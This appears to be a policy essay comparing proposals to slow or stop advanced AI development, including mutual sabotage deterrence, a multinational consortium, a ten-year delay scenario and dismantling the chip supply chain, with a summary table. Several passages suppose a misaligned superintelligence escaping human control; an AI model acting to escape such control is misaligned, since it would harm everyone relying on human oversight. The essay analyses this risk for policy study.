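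MAIM also permits much more AI development. Sabotage is meant to answer a bid for dominance, so two rivals that advance side by side may never give each other a reason to attack. If the book is right, they could reach superintelligence together and destroy everyone. The threat of sabotage would prevent this only if governments recognised loss of control as a danger and roughly agreed on the point at which that danger began.

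Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment after an attack. Sabotage has to come before a project succeeds, so rivals must notice the project in time. They also have to keep interfering. If they spoiled 80 percent of a project's training runs, and each run had an independent chance of escaping, the project would still complete at least one of ten attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

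If each training run takes two months, ten attempts take less than two years. Sabotage could delay such a project, but could stop it only if the developers gave up or the attacks destroyed their hardware.

Barnett and Scher add that under MAIM, companies would have to protect their models well enough to keep them from terrorists, but not so well that foreign governments could no longer watch or sabotage the projects. They think both are probably feasible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, though less certainly so if that changes.

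Hendrycks and colleagues make a strong political case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that governments already have reasons to threaten each other's AI projects, and that the practical task is to make this situation stable. MAIM requires no treaty, and a leader who doubts that AI will kill everyone may still fear a rival's victory. Barnett and Scher agree that MAIM needs little cooperation, and suggest studying whether it could lead to a treaty. States that feared sabotage might accept inspections in return for a promise that nobody would attack them. MAIM would then be a way to reach a ban, though a dangerous one if negotiations came too late.

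### One project for the world

Another way to end the race is to have the competitors build AI together. In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it jointly, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else. Companies could continue to develop narrow AI.

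Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian project to develop AI safely, securely and in the global interest. Working together would remove much of the competition between them. But unlike CERN, whose physicists can publish their results for everyone to use, the project would need secrecy to stop its members from taking copies of the model for their own use.

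A joint project would give its members less reason to fight than the US national project in MIRI's comparison, as long as they trusted it to share power as well as benefits. Barnett and Scher base the national project on ideas from Leopold Aschenbrenner and from Amodei's earlier writing. In that scenario, the American government would race to build advanced AI and then use it to take control of AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high because other countries would have reason to resist.

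MAGIC would need nearly all the inspections in the draft agreement, because governments would still have to find forbidden training runs outside the consortium. They would also have to supervise the consortium, whose staff could advance AI faster than anyone else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis describe who should build advanced AI once states have agreed to stop everyone else, but they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws it would require.

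If alignment proved very hard, a consortium without rivals could wait. But the moratorium would not apply to it, so safety would depend on its leaders recognising the problem and resisting governments that were paying for results. Defection would also be dangerous, because a member could steal the world's most advanced model or leave with scientists who knew how to build it.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that international control doesn't help while nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. MAGIC's supporters can answer that researchers need capable models to find out how, and that a secure organisation with no competitors is the best place to study them. Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept part of this, since the final stage of their own plan is a cautious, globally monitored project. But they want strong evidence that alignment works before anyone develops more capable AI, while MAGIC's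 developers would gather much of that evidence during development.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people cannot hold off superintelligence for good but can slow it down until the world is ready.

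To choose between this plan and others, Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. The two countries would then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S, a full shutdown (he links to MIRI's draft agreement). If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing and looking for ways to slow China down.

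The AI Futures Project therefore treats MIRI's treaty as an acceptable outcome, but unlike MIRI it also has a plan in case China can't be persuaded. MIRI would object that under Plan B whoever wins the race still builds something that nobody can control. Lifland answers that a slower race gives researchers more time, but this helps only if the extra time is enough to solve alignment. Plan B also creates a political problem. Chinese leaders who know that the United States will resume development if talks fail may take the negotiations more seriously, or they may start preparing for the race.

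Plan A has one advantage over a halt if a state cheats. Under the draft agreement, developers who follow the rules stop advancing, so a secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents could overtake everyone. The same project would find it harder to catch up under Plan A, because legitimate developers keep advancing slowly. It would have less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 60 million H100-equivalents that the world may have had by December 2026. Continued progress protects other countries from a cheater that controls its AI, but does little about one that builds a misaligned superintelligence.

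Slow development is also harder to monitor than a halt. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs can treat any unapproved large run as a violation. Under Plan A, they would have to judge whether a permitted project was moving too fast or using a forbidden method.

The scenario also recommends eventually handing most of the remaining problems to AI systems, though it acknowledges that making those systems competent enough may be very difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell whether to trust such systems, but ten years would give researchers much longer to find out than the companies' current plans do. If they still could not tell in 2040, a further delay would be needed to meet Lifland's stated goal of preventing dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

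### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Some supporters of a halt want to get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. That is much more severe than MIRI's draft agreement, which keeps both in use under inspection.

The supply chain is concentrated enough to make this conceivable. Besides TSMC and ASML, it depends on the German company Zeiss for the optics in ASML's machines, and on mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina for most of the high-purity quartz the industry uses to make silicon. All of these are in the United States or places friendly to it. Governments could buy out the companies and pay owners of unrecorded chips more than the market price. They would then have to watch people with the relevant expertise in case they started again elsewhere.

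The agreement would bind every member state from the start, whether or not a dangerous model had appeared. Inspectors would check that factories stayed closed and that owners had handed over their chips, which is simpler than checking what millions of working chips compute. A state that left the agreement would have to rebuild its chip industry, which could take a decade or more, before it could train a large model.

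Supporters also argue that removing the hardware early would protect civil liberties. If governments leave the chips in place while dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, they may gradually extend surveillance to smaller and smaller computers. If they wait for a disaster, they may start bombing data centres. This is a serious answer to critics who expect a long ban to end in a police state, but it becomes weaker every year as chips spread and people download more capable models that can run on whatever hardware remains.

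This plan would also require much greater sacrifices than MIRI's draft. People would lose most existing AI as well as future improvements, alignment researchers would lose the models they study, and investors would lose a great deal of money. Supporters reply that phones and laptops have improved little in recent years, so consumers would give up little apart from AI. But a cluster that somebody managed to hide would be more valuable than under any other plan, because no government would have comparable computing power.

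### Disagreements about alignment and about politics

Much of the choice between these plans depends on how quickly research can reduce the danger. Suppose it removes the same share of the remaining risk each year, and a government wants to cut the risk to one-twentieth of its present level, from 20 percent to 1 percent for example. With a delay of *t* years, research has to remove this share every year:

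1 − 0.05^(1/*t*)

The required rate is 78 percent a year for the two extra years that Amodei hopes for, 26 percent for the ten years in Plan A, and under 4 percent for the eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. Nobody has measured the real rate. Amodei's plan makes sense if you think research on current models can achieve a very high rate, but looks hopeless if you think the field still lacks the basic science.

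MIRI and the supporters of MAGIC both want a worldwide moratorium, so their dispute is also mostly about alignment. They disagree about whether a careful group could learn to build superintelligence safely by building increasingly capable AI. MIRI's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is more political. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about loss of control, but they expect governments to act on fear of each other sooner than accept a common authority.

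Politics also accounts for much of the difference between Plan A and Plan S. Lifland would accept either, so the choice between them depends largely on what the United States and China would sign and how they would respond to cheating. Amodei, unlike MIRI, considers a pause both politically infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks people can build AI safely. New evidence that alignment was very hard could persuade him that a pause was desirable, but he could still think it politically infeasible.

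| Plan | What triggers a stop | Whom it binds | What someone must verify | If alignment is very hard | If one party defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing | Each much more capable model, or a finding of unacceptable risk | Companies under US law | How companies use new models | An agency can extend the wait or block models | US penalties; export controls abroad |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | A rival's bid for dominance | Nobody formally | Rivals' progress, mainly by espionage | Rivals may still advance together | Sabotage, with a risk of war |
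| MAGIC | Advanced development outside the consortium | Everyone except the consortium | Outside training and the consortium's own work | The consortium must choose to wait | Theft of models or knowledge |
| Plan A | An agreement to slow down | The United States and China first | The speed and methods of permitted work | Delay beyond 2040 | Plan B, a slow race |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Fixed limits on computation | All members, with force possible against others | Chips, their use and research | The halt continues | Sanctions, sabotage or strikes |
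| Dismantling the supply chain | Immediate closure | All members | Closed factories and surrendered chips | The halt continues | The defector must rebuild, unless it hid chips |
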